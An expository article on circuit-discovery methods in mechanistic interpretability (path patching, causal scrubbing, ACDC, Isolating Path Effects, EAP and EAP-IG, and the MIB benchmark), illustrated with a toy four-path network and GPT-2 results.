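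Researchers sometimes compare averages on purpose. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of asking a model which of two animals is bigger. The model may prefer one animal's name simply because it is more common, and a researcher interested in facts about animals may not want to explain that preference. Adding the same questions with "smaller" in place of "bigger" makes the preference cancel in the average. A commenter on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* argues that researchers sometimes want to explain the average itself, such as why a model does well on a validation set. But a matching average does not show that the listed paths produce the model's answers to individual questions. To test that, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend measures in which differences cannot cancel between prompts.

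These measures can still miss errors in a hypothesis. If it leaves out one path that adds 1 to the output and another that subtracts 1, the errors cancel within each prompt, and both paths appear unimportant. A large error on a rare kind of prompt may also barely affect the average, or never appear in the sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) emphasises that a patching score is always an average over a particular population of interventions, so researchers need to report how they chose both the prompts and the patches.

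### Different graphs for the same model

A hypothesis can only refer to paths in the graph, and the researcher decides how to draw the graph. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues allow any rewriting of the graph that leaves the model's output the same for every input. For example, the researcher can split a layer into heads, or split an activation into its average and its deviation from the average. The average is the same for all inputs, so only the deviation can matter.

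Redwood Research's companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, shows how useful rewriting a model's computational graph can be. Its model also had induction heads 1.5 and 1.6, and three first-layer heads often attended to earlier copies of the current token. Since identical tokens have identical embeddings in this model, attending to a copy gives the same result as attending to the current token. The researchers therefore rewrote the output of each of these three heads as the output it would have if it attended only to the current token, plus a remainder. Treating the remainder as unimportant in the induction heads' queries raised the loss recovered from 76% to 86%. The original graph could not express this hypothesis because it contained only each head's whole output.

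The same freedom can make a false claim about the mechanism look correct. In the four-path example, *m* is always 2*s* in an ordinary run, so replacing *r* = max(0, *s* + *m* − 3) with *r* = max(0, 3*s* − 3) leaves the output the same for every *s* but removes the edge from *m* to *r*. To test the claim that the receiver takes nothing from *m*, one sets *s*₄ to 0 in the original graph. This lowers *y* from 9 to 6, so the claim explains 67%. In the rewritten graph, there is nothing to patch, so the same claim explains 100%. To learn how the model computes its answer, one needs a graph that follows the computation the model actually performs. Splitting a sum into its terms preserves that computation, but replacing a component's input with an equivalent formula does not.

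Miller and colleagues list six less obvious choices that also affect the score, including whether to patch nodes, edges or paths, which token positions to patch, and what values to insert. They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, described the indirect-object circuit in terms of edges but tested it by replacing whole nodes. Miller and colleagues found that small changes like this can alter a circuit's score considerably, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare, even for the same circuit.

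## Patching one edge and isolating one whole path

Researchers use the name "path patching" for at least two interventions. Edge patching replaces what one component (the sender) contributes to one input of a later component (the receiver), then recomputes everything after the receiver. Isolating a whole path changes the signal along one complete chain of components and keeps every other route at its original value, including other routes out of the same components.

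Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the name "path patching" for any set of paths. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) describes Wang and colleagues' four passes as a way to measure one edge. *APP* (2025) uses the name for a search for important components and treats work on edges as a separate line of research. Readers therefore need to check which components the experimenter recomputed to know what a published effect measures.

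### An edge is part of many paths

In the four-path example, patching the edge *s*→*m* gives the middle component *s* = 0, while the receiver and the output still get *s* = 2 directly. The receiver and the output both respond to the change in *m*, and *y* drops by 7. This is the sum of the effects of the two paths that use the edge, 4 for *s*→*m*→*y* and 3 for *s*→*m*→*r*→*y*. Isolating *s*→*m*→*r*→*y* lowers *y* by only 3.

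An edge effect is not always such a sum:

| Edge patched | Paths that use it | Sum of the separate path effects | Drop in *y* from patching the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*→*y* | *s*→*y* | 2 | 2 |
| *s*→*r* | *s*→*r*→*y* | 2 | 2 |
| *s*→*m* | *s*→*m*→*y*, *s*→*m*→*r*→*y* | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 |
| *m*→*y* | *s*→*m*→*y* | 4 | 4 |
| *m*→*r* | *s*→*m*→*r*→*y* | 3 | 3 |
| *r*→*y* | *s*→*r*→*y*, *s*→*m*→*r*→*y* | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 |

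The excess for *r*→*y* comes from the interaction at the rectifier. Patching *m*→*r* gives the same result as isolating *s*→*m*→*r*→*y* because no other path uses that edge.

In a transformer, nearly every edge belongs to many paths. For example, a signal that reaches the query of name-mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small can go through or around the next MLP layer, and then has 74 options in each of the last two layers. The signal can therefore reach the output in 2 × 74² = 10,952 ways, and patching the edge from S-inhibition head 8.6 to this query covers all of them.

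This breadth is useful for measuring how much the answer depends on what 9.9 receives from 8.6. To measure how much of the signal from 8.6 reaches the output because 9.9 itself writes the answer, one has to isolate the path from 8.6 through the query of 9.9 directly to the output. Both results can be correct even if they differ widely.

### ACDC: a search made of edge patches

Conmy and colleagues automated the backward search with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit DisCovery, or ACDC. It starts with the full graph and removes edges until only a circuit remains:

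1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompts and store every activation.
2. Sort the components so that the output comes first and the input last.
3. Take the next component and go through its incoming edges one at a time. For each edge, replace the message with its stored counterfactual value and run the graph on the original prompts.
4. Measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities are from the full model's. If the edge's removal increases this distance by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
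5. Continue until every component has had its turn.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

When ACDC removes an edge, that edge keeps its counterfactual value for the rest of the search. ACDC therefore tests whether the current circuit, with all earlier removals still in place, can also do without the next edge. Testing each edge in an otherwise intact model would show whether the full model can do without it.

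The four-path example shows the difference. Let the distance be how far *y* is from 9, and let τ be 2.5:

| Edge, in order of testing | *y* before the test | *y* without the edge | Increase in distance | Decision | Effect in the intact network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r*→*y* | 9 | 6 | 3 | keep | 3 |
| *m*→*y* | 9 | 5 | 4 | keep | 4 |
| *s*→*y* | 9 | 7 | 2 | remove | 2 |
| *m*→*r* | 7 | 4 | 3 | keep | 3 |
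| *s*→*r* | 7 | 5 | 2 | remove | 2 |
| *s*→*m* | 5 | 0 | 5 | keep | 7 |

By the time ACDC tests *s*→*m*, the receiver has lost its direct input from *s*, and its value is 1 instead of 3. That value can now drop by less, so the effect of the edge is 5 instead of 7. The finished circuit gives *y* = 5, which is 4 below the original, even though neither removal lowered *y* by more than 2.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. With τ = 4.5, ACDC would remove *r*→*y*, *m*→*y* and *s*→*y*, changing *y* by 3, 4 and 2 respectively and leaving *y* at 0 with no circuit. Testing every edge in the intact network with the same threshold would keep only *s*→*m*, which is no better because no remaining edge carries the signal onward from *m*.

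In the finished circuit, the original input affects the output only along paths whose edges all survived. ACDC's result is therefore a list of important paths, and its final distance measures how well they reproduce the model when all other paths carry the same counterfactual input. But a set of edges cannot express every list of paths. Suppose a component reads from *p* and *q* and sends its output to *u* and *v*, and only the routes from *p* to *u* and from *q* to *v* matter. A circuit that contains the four necessary edges also contains the routes from *p* to *v* and from *q* to *u*. Separating the routes that matter from those that don't requires two versions of the middle component, which treeify provides.

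### What ACDC finds and misses

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on 50 indirect-object prompts from one template, with three-name prompts as counterfactuals. At a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. On the greater-than task, one run kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had identified.

The nine-head circuit did not include the negative name-movers, which appeared only at a much lower threshold of 0.00398, where ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges. Many heads in this larger circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11, do not appear in Wang and colleagues' account. They could be false positives or heads that the manual search missed, since the manual circuit is an imperfect standard.

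When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, ACDC did not find the negative name-movers at any threshold. Removing one of these heads raises the logit difference, so a rule that keeps a component only if its removal lowers the score will always discard them. The KL divergence is sensitive to changes in either direction, but ACDC still missed these heads when using it unless the threshold was very low.

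The order of the tests also affects the results. ACDC goes from later layers to earlier ones, but the researcher has to choose an order for the heads within a layer. In the two-layer induction model, Conmy and colleagues got better results by going from the lowest-numbered head to the highest, the reverse of the order they used elsewhere.

Order matters most when either of two inputs is enough to produce the output. In the earlier example *y* = max(*a*, *b*), with both inputs at 3, replacing either one in the intact network has no effect. ACDC removes the input it tests first, because *y* stays at 3. Removing the other one would then lower *y* to 0, so ACDC keeps it. ACDC therefore finds one input, while testing each separately finds none, but which one it finds depends only on the order. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a tiny transformer in which an MLP layer acts as an OR gate on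 the outputs of two heads.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that reversing the experiment solves this problem but misses inputs that are needed together. If both inputs start at 0, restoring either one raises max(*a*, *b*) to 3, so separate tests find both. But if the component needs both inputs, as in *y* = min(*a*, *b*), restoring only one leaves *y* at 0, so separate tests miss both. Replacing either one in the original run does reveal its effect, because *y* falls from 3 to 0. Chen and colleagues therefore modified ACDC to add the effects from the two directions and use the sum to determine whether to remove an edge.

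They also compared the edges found by restoring and by replacing on the indirect-object task. Edges found only by restoring should be the interchangeable ones, and they mostly connected heads with the same role to a shared receiver, such as several induction heads to one S-inhibition head. Edges found only by replacing tended to come from heads with different roles. For example, an induction head seemed to depend on input from both previous-token and duplicate-token heads. This fits the redundancy that Wang and colleagues had found among the name-movers. However, the classification is reliable only if the two circuits are about the same size, because the extra edges in a much larger circuit would appear to be detectable only by the method that produced it.

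Real components can also fall between the types. The receiver in the four-path example mostly behaves as if it needs both inputs, but *m* can activate it weakly by itself.

Using both directions made the results more stable. Over 30 runs with different random seeds, ordinary ACDC circuits of 1,000 edges differed from one another by about 22 more edges, on average, than circuits from the combined version did. Removing the combined circuit from the model also did more damage than removing the ordinary one. But the two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well when run alone, so the additional edges matter mainly to someone who wants to know everything the model can use.

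*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) discusses ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, alongside later methods that learn a mask over all the edges by optimisation. According to Chen and colleagues, the later methods also tend to keep only one of two interchangeable edges, and the mask's starting values determine which.

### Passing a change along one path

Brunello and colleagues score whole paths instead of edges. Their method, Isolating Path Effects (IPE), starts with an ordinary run on the original prompt to get each component's input *x*. It then calculates how a change at the start of a path alters each component along it.

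For a path *a* → *b* → *c* → output, let *f*ₐ, *f*_b and *f*_c be the functions that the three components compute, and let Δ be the change in a component's output. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the change at the start. To remove the path, set Δₐ = −*f*ₐ(*x*ₐ), which subtracts the whole message. To replace it with a counterfactual, set Δₐ = *f*ₐ(*x*′ₐ) − *f*ₐ(*x*ₐ), where *x*′ₐ is the counterfactual input.
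2. Add this change to the original input of *b* and find how the output of *b* changes: Δ_b = *f*_b(*x*_b + Δₐ) − *f*_b(*x*_b).
3. Do the same for *c*: Δ_c = *f*_c(*x*_c + Δ_b) − *f*_c(*x*_c).
4. Add Δ_c to the original final residual stream, compute the logits, and compare them with the original ones.

Each component receives its original input, altered only by the change that arrives along the path. The change in *b* goes only to *c*, even though many other components read *b*'s output in an ordinary run. IPE evaluates only the components on the path, so scoring one path does not take a full forward pass.

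For *s*→*m*→*r*→*y* in the four-path example, *s* changes by 0 − 2 = −2. The middle component doubles this, so its output changes by −4. On the original input, the receiver's sum before the rectifier is 2 + 4 − 3 = 3. Adding −4 gives −1, which the rectifier sets to 0, so *r* changes by −3. The output is then 9 − 3 = 6, which matches Pearl's path-specific effect. Brunello and colleagues contrast IPE with earlier path patching, which they say always affects several paths that share edges. That is true of the four-pass algorithm, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' definition already allows a hypothesis about a single path. IPE adds a direct way to compute the effect and a search for paths worth testing.

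The removal and counterfactual versions agree here only because the counterfactual *s* is 0. If it were 1, the changes along the path would be −1, −2 and −2, so the counterfactual version would lower *y* by 2 while removal would still lower it by 3. In a language model, removing the embedding of "John" also removes the information that the word is a name, while a counterfactual such as "Sarah" preserves that information.

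### Searching back from the output

GPT-2 small has about 3 × 10²² paths, too many for IPE to score them all. IPE starts at the logits, with a partial path from each component that feeds directly into them. It scores each partial path by changing the component's whole output and passing the change along the path to the logits. If the score reaches a chosen minimum, IPE extends the path backwards by one component in every possible way and scores the results. A path is complete when it reaches the embeddings.

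With a minimum score of 2.5, the search in the four-path example keeps *r*→*y* (3) and *m*→*y* (4) and drops *s*→*y* (2). It then extends *r*→*y* to *m*→*r*→*y* (3) and drops *s*→*r*→*y* (2). The complete paths that remain are *s*→*m*→*y*, with a score of 4, and *s*→*m*→*r*→*y*, with a score of 3. These paths use the same four edges that ACDC kept, but their scores also show how the effect of 7 through *s*→*m* divides between them.

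Dropping a partial path relies on the assumption that no extension of it can have a larger effect. Brunello and colleagues state this assumption and support it by observing that longer paths tend to have less influence. It can fail when signals cancel. Suppose that *p* = 3*s*, *q* = −2*s* and *y* = *r* = *p* + *q*, with *s* = 2 originally and 0 in the counterfactual. Then *p* = 6, *q* = −4 and *r* = 2, so replacing *r* lowers *y* by 2. Extending the path to *p*→*r*→*y* raises the effect to 6, because *y* falls from 2 to −4. Extending it to *q*→*r*→*y* gives an effect of −4, because *y* rises from 2 to 6. A search with a minimum effect of 3 drops *r*→*y* before testing either extension. If *q* were −3*s*, *r* would always be 0, and a search with any positive minimum would miss both paths.

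In a linear network, the counterfactual score of a partial path is the sum of the scores of all its complete extensions, so the assumption is safe there if the extensions all push the output in the same direction and risky otherwise. GPT-2 small appears to contain some paths that push in opposite directions, such as those from heads 0.1 and 3.0 through the S-inhibition heads' values and keys.

Missing these paths may not matter to someone who wants a small circuit that reproduces the model's answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues likewise treat paths that roughly cancel as unimportant, and ACDC with τ = 3 would also remove *r*→*y* here. But the cancellation may depend on the prompts. On an input where *q* contributes nothing, the full 6 from *p* would reach the output through a path that the search had rejected.

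Redundant inputs cause a different problem. If *r* = max(*a*, *b*) with both inputs at 3, the search keeps *r*→*y* with a score of 3. It then tries extending the path to *a* and to *b*, gets a score of 0 both times, and ends without a complete path. ACDC would have found one of the two inputs, because it leaves the first corrupted while it tests the second.

### How much of the indirect-object circuit IPE recovers

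Brunello and colleagues compared their results for GPT-2 small with Wang and colleagues' circuit, leaving out the negative name-movers. With a minimum score of 10⁻⁴, the paths IPE found contained 97.5% of the circuit's nodes but only 47.6% of its edges. The paper is inconsistent about whether the score in this run was a change in logits or probabilities, which makes the threshold hard to interpret. The removal and counterfactual versions missed different nodes, and together they found all the nodes in the circuit.

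These percentages measure only how much of the reference circuit the search recovered. A search that kept every path would score 100% on both, so the high figure for nodes is not evidence that IPE leaves out irrelevant components. Nodes are also easier to recover than edges, because a node counts if any accepted path passes through it, while an edge counts only if an accepted path uses that exact connection. Brunello and colleagues attribute the lower figure for edges to the number of possible edges, which grows with the square of the number of nodes.

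The reference may also explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues described connections between groups of heads but did not test every pair separately. Conmy and colleagues turned that description into a list of 1,041 edges by connecting every member of one group to every member of the next. If Brunello and colleagues' list was made in a similar way, some of the edges that IPE missed may have little effect in the model.

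Lowering the minimum score recovers more edges, but the number of paths grows exponentially, and many new paths only repeat edges the search has already found. To compare IPE with edge-based methods, Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of all accepted paths that contain it. If the search accepts all four paths in the four-path example, *s*→*m* gets 7, which matches its edge effect. But *r*→*y* gets 5, although patching that edge lowers *y* by only 3. An edge can therefore rank highly because many overlapping paths run through it, even if removing it would have a much smaller effect than its score suggests.

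## The cost of exact patching and estimates from gradients

Exact patching runs the model again for every edge or path it tests. Testing one sender and one receiver takes seconds, but searching a whole model can take tens of thousands of runs. Researchers have reduced the number of runs by testing fewer components or by estimating the effects from gradients.

### Counting forward passes

In the four-pass algorithm, passes A and B store the outputs of all the heads, so the experimenter runs them only once per batch of prompts. Passes C and D depend on the sender, so the experimenter repeats them for each head tested. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small against one set of receivers therefore takes 2 + 2 × 144 = 290 passes per batch.

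Some of these passes are unnecessary. When the receiver is the final residual stream, pass C already produces the logits, which leaves 2 + 144 = 146 passes. When the receivers are the queries of name-movers in layers 9 and 10, heads in layers 10 and 11 cannot affect them, so 120 senders remain and the total is 2 + 2 × 120 = 242. A pass can also start at the first layer that changes, because everything before it is the same as in pass B.

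Testing every pair of heads separately takes far more passes. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers with 144 pairs of heads in each, and each pair of heads has three connections, through the later head's query, key or value. That makes 28,512 connections. Pass C doesn't depend on the choice of receiver, so one run for each of the 132 heads below the last layer can record every later query, key and value. But pass D changes one input at a time, so it must run 28,512 times. The total is 28,646 passes per batch.

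### Freezing the MLP layers as well

Pass C is necessary because the MLP layers between the sender and the receiver respond to the change. If the experimenter freezes these layers too, the sender's output is the only term of the residual stream that differs when it reaches the receiver. Write *x* for the original stream at the receiver, and *a* and *a′* for the sender's original and counterfactual outputs. The changed stream is then

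*x* + (*a′* − *a*).

Passes A and B already supply all three vectors, so the experimenter can add *a′* − *a* to the receiver's input, apply the normalisation, and go straight to pass D.

In the four-path example, adding −2 to the receiver's original sum of 3 gives 1, the same value as pass C with *m* frozen.

With this shortcut, one set of receivers takes 146 passes instead of 290. The MLP layers are now separate nodes, so testing them as senders adds 12 passes. The shortcut doesn't work in Wang and colleagues' version, which recomputes the MLP layers.

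### Where 32,491 edges come from

Most automated searches use the graph in which the MLP layers are also nodes. We can count its edges in GPT-2 small by numbering the layers ℓ = 0 to 11. Before layer ℓ, the stream contains the embedding and the outputs of 13 components (12 heads and an MLP layer) from each earlier layer, for a total of 1 + 13ℓ terms. The 12 heads in layer ℓ have 36 inputs in total, each of which receives all these terms. The layer's MLP receives the same terms plus the outputs of the 12 heads in its own layer.

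| Layer | Terms in the stream before the heads | Edges into the heads | Edges into the MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 36 | 13 |
| 1 | 14 | 504 | 26 |
| 2 | 27 | 972 | 39 |
| 11 | 144 | 5,184 | 156 |
| All 12 layers | | 31,320 | 1,014 |

The logits receive the embedding and all 156 components, which adds 157 edges. The total is 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491, which matches the count for this model in *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026).

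Other studies count the edges in the same model differently. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923. The extra 432 are exactly three per head, probably because their graph also includes a link from each query, key and value to the head itself. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) lets all the heads in a layer share one input, which leaves only 2,041 edges. A circuit of 200 edges is therefore about 10% of Senthil Kumar's graph but about 0.6% of Conmy and colleagues' graph.

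### Edges and paths in larger models

A component can send a signal to every later component, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. The number of paths grows much faster, because each additional layer multiplies it (by 74 in GPT-2 small).

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads and MLP layers | Edges | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 156 | 32,491 | 3 × 10²² |
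| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 528 | 386,713 | 4 × 10³⁶ |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 1,056 | 1,592,881 | 2 × 10⁷³ |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 1,248 | 2,235,025 | 5 × 10¹⁰⁴ |

The two Llama models have the same number of heads per layer, but the larger one has twice as many layers. So it has about four times as many edges, and its number of paths is the square of the smaller model's. The number of parameters matters less than the number of components. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than Llama 3 8B, but it has more components and therefore more edges.

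Wu and Barez timed ACDC, which tests one edge at a time, on a single indirect-object prompt in GPT-2 Large. It took about 18,000 seconds, or five hours, to find a circuit on an A100 GPU, while two gradient methods took less than 10 seconds each. ACDC averaged only about 22 milliseconds per edge, but GPT-2 Large has 810,703 edges by the count above. Senthil Kumar compared circuits on 32 combinations of model and task but could run ACDC on only eight.

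### Pruning heads before patching

Ruling out some heads before the search starts can save time. Accelerated Path Patching (*APP*) combines an automatic version of Wang and colleagues' backward search with pruning, which normally removes parts of a model to make it smaller and faster.

The procedure scores each head in two ways. The first score, from an existing pruning algorithm called FLAP, combines the size of the head's weights with statistics about its activations. The second multiplies the size of the weights by the difference between the activations on the original and counterfactual prompts. The difference matters because a head with the same output on both prompts can have no effect as a sender. The procedure then applies path patching only to the heads that survive pruning by at least one of the scores.

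Pruning removed at least 56% of the heads on average and reduced the computation by 59.63% to 93.27%, depending on the model and task. Computation can fall by more than the share of heads removed because the search tests senders against receivers, and pruning leaves fewer of both.

The circuits changed too. In the table below, performance is the share of the model's logit difference that remains when all heads outside the circuit have counterfactual values.

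| Model and task | Heads found: full search | Heads found: after pruning | Performance: full search | Performance: after pruning | Original heads recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 21 | 19 | 97.0% | 82.5% | 86% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 8 | 18 | 79.7% | 76.7% | 88% |
| GPT-2 Large, indirect object | 193 | 92 | 92.6% | 68.3% | 48% |
| GPT-2 Large, gendered pronouns | 73 | 23 | 73.9% | 79.7% | 34% |
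| Qwen2.5 7B, indirect object | 121 | 137 | 61.1% | 61.9% | 74% |

Across four models and five tasks, the faster search recovered an average of 64% of the heads that the full search found. Average performance fell to 70.4%, from a reported 76.0% with the full search, although the paper's individual results for the full search average 74.6%.

GPT-2 Large did better on gendered pronouns with 23 heads than with 73, so the full search had probably included heads that the task doesn't need. But the same model lost 24 percentage points on the indirect-object task, and the later search cannot restore a head that pruning has removed. Both searches also leave out the MLP layers as nodes, although these layers perform most of the computation in the greater-than task. The method is therefore more useful for a first survey of a large model than for establishing which heads the model needs.

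### Replacing a run with a gradient

A gradient can estimate the effects of all the edges at once. Let *F*(*x*) be the model's score, such as the logit difference, as a function of the input *x* to one receiver, with everything after the receiver recomputed. Patching an edge changes *x* by *a′* − *a*, so the exact drop in the score is

*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* + *a′* − *a*).

If *F* were a straight line, its slope at *x* would be enough to calculate this drop. The estimate treats it as one:

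estimated drop = (*a* − *a′*) · ∇*F*(*x*).

The gradient ∇*F*(*x*) contains the slope for each entry of the receiver's input, and the dot product adds up the effects of changing all the entries.

A forward pass on each prompt gives *a* and *a′* for every sender. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient at every receiver. Estimating each edge's effect then takes only a dot product. For GPT-2 small, two forward passes and one backward pass replace more than 32,000 runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced this method as edge attribution patching (EAP) in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023).

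In the four-path example, the edge *m*→*r* carries 4 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual. The receiver's sum is 3, where the rectifier has a slope of 1, so EAP estimates a drop of 4 × 1 = 4. The true drop is 3, because the rectifier's output stops falling once the sum reaches zero. The estimate doesn't account for this because it uses only the slope at 3.

Averaging the slope over the whole change corrects the error. As the message from *m* falls from 4 to 0, the receiver's sum falls from 3 to −1. The slope is 1 for the first three quarters of the way and 0 for the last quarter, so its average is 0.75, and 4 × 0.75 = 3. Multiplying the average slope by the change always gives the exact effect of an edge, because adding up a function's slope along a line gives its total change. But computing a separate average for every edge would require several runs per edge, so it would not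 save computation, which is the reason for using an estimate.

The error can be much larger when the starting slope is nearly zero. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the first position's score is 6 higher than the second's. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.998. If patching the query lowers the first position's score by 8, its weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. The slope at the starting point is only about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is a drop of 0.02. EAP could therefore almost entirely miss a signal that redirects a head's attention, like the output of the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small.

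### How EAP-IG averages the gradient

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov reduced this problem in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) with a method called EAP-IG. "IG" stands for integrated gradients, an established technique that averages gradients at points between two inputs. EAP-IG moves the whole input from the counterfactual to the original in a few steps, instead of changing each edge separately.

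Let *z* and *z′* be the token embeddings of the two prompts. With *K* steps, the model runs on the mixtures

*z′* + (*k*/*K*)(*z* − *z′*), for *k* = 1, 2, …, *K*.

At each step, a backward pass gives the gradient at every receiver. EAP-IG averages these gradients over the steps and multiplies the average by *a* − *a′*, as before. With one step, the only mixture is the original prompt, so EAP-IG gives the same result as EAP. The number of passes depends on *K* but not on the number of edges.

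The four-path example shows how this differs from averaging along each edge. If we treat *s* as the input embedding and move it from 0 to 2, the middle component changes with it, so the receiver's sum is 3*s* − 3. The rectifier's slope is 0 for the first half of the move and 1 for the second half. With many steps, the average slope is 0.5, and *m*→*r* gets a score of 4 × 0.5 = 2.

| Edge | Exact drop | EAP | EAP-IG, 5 steps | EAP-IG, many steps |
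|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*→*y* | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *s*→*r* | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| *s*→*m* | 7 | 8 | 6.4 | 6 |
| *m*→*y* | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *m*→*r* | 3 | 4 | 2.4 | 2 |
| *r*→*y* | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum for the three edges from *s* | 11 | 12 | 9.6 | 9 |

EAP overestimates the effect of *m*→*r*, and EAP-IG underestimates it. But the EAP-IG scores for the edges leaving *s* add up to 9, the effect of replacing the whole signal. EAP-IG divides this total among the edges as they all change together, so using more steps does not make its scores converge on the exact effects of single edges.

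Another version, EAP-IG-activations, interpolates the activations inside the model, one layer at a time. It takes about *K* runs for each layer. With five steps, that is about 60 runs for GPT-2 small, compared with five when interpolating only the embeddings.

Senthil Kumar compared gradient scores with exact single-edge patching in GPT-2, using a variant of EAP-IG that gradually changes every edge from its counterfactual value to its original one. The test used 16 indirect-object prompts and a coarse graph with 325 edges, in which each attention layer was one node. The rank correlation between the scores and the exact effects was 0.545, compared with −0.055 for a random ranking. The scores therefore contain information about the exact effects, but they can rank an individual edge quite wrongly.

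Brunello and colleagues had less success using gradients to search for paths. Searching from the embeddings requires estimating how much an unfinished path will affect the output. They used the gradient at the next component's input for this, but the estimates were poor in the lower layers, where early choices determine which paths the search can still find. They therefore searched backwards from the output.

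### Two scores for a circuit

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing these methods. Its tasks are indirect-object identification, arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Each method scores every edge, and the benchmark uses those scores to build circuits of increasing size. Edges outside the circuit carry counterfactual values.

For each circuit *C*, let *m*(*C*) be the logit difference between the correct answers to the original and counterfactual prompts. Let *m*(*N*) be its value for the full model and *m*(∅) its value when every edge carries the counterfactual. The circuit's faithfulness is

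*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)).

Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit recovers nothing and 1 if it matches the model. It exceeds 1 if the circuit favors the correct answer more strongly than the model does, for example because it leaves out the negative name-movers.

The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and combines the results into two scores. With *k* as the proportion of edges in the circuit *C*ₖ, they are

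CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for methods that find edges which help the model answer correctly. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for methods whose circuits behave like the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the parts that make a model perform well and CMD for explaining everything it does on a task, including its mistakes.

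Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. If a method's circuits recover nothing until they contain all the edges, its CPR is 0.25 and its CMD is 0.75, because the two largest sizes in the test are 50% and 100% and the benchmark draws a straight line between them. Random circuits in GPT-2 small got exactly these scores. A method whose circuits recover nothing below 2% of the edges and everything above that would have a CMD of about 0.02. In GPT-2 small, 2% is 650 edges, already more than most people would want to inspect. Two methods with nearly equal CMDs can therefore differ greatly on small circuits.

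*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also objects that CMD penalises a method for correctly finding components with strong negative effects. These components have large absolute scores, so they enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness. This matters most for small circuits, since a larger circuit can also include the positive components that outweigh the negative ones in the full model.

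### Exact patching does not always win

The table below compares the methods on GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5 0.5B. "IOI" is the indirect-object task, and "MCQA" is a set of multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. Most of the figures come from Brunello and colleagues; those for EAP-IG with interpolated inputs come from Mueller and colleagues.

| Method | GPT-2 IOI: CPR | GPT-2 IOI: CMD | Qwen IOI: CPR | Qwen IOI: CMD | Qwen MCQA: CPR | Qwen MCQA: CMD |
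|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | – | 0.03 | – | 0.02 | – | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 1.82 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Isolating Path Effects, removal | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
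| Isolating Path Effects, counterfactual | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The CPR of 2.30 and the CMD of 0.02 for exact patching in GPT-2 must come from different circuits. If faithfulness averages 2.30, its average distance from 1, which CMD measures, is at least 1.30. For CPR, the benchmark presumably ranks edges by signed effect, which leaves out harmful edges, and for CMD it presumably ranks them by the absolute size of the effect.

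Exact edge patching has the best CPR on GPT-2 and ties for the best CMD, but on Qwen it does much worse than EAP-IG, which only estimates the effects that exact patching measures. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures each edge separately, although a circuit's performance depends on what happens when many edges change together.

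For the second reason, gradients can do better than exact patching when inputs are interchangeable. In the earlier example *y* = max(*a*, *b*), with both inputs at 3, exact patching gives both edges a score of 0 and may leave both out of the circuit. Software that splits the gradient equally between tied inputs gives each edge a score of 1.5, and the two scores add up to the effect of replacing both inputs. But interactions are probably not the whole explanation, because uniform gradient sampling, which learns which edges to keep by evaluating many at once, still had a worse CMD (0.20) than EAP on the Qwen questions.

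Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to perform the indirect-object task with a known circuit. They measured how well each method ranked the true edges above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81, EAP 0.73 and exact patching 0.28. Too few examples would normally push a ranking towards chance, not well below it, so this result suggests a systematic problem, though Mueller and colleagues do not identify one.

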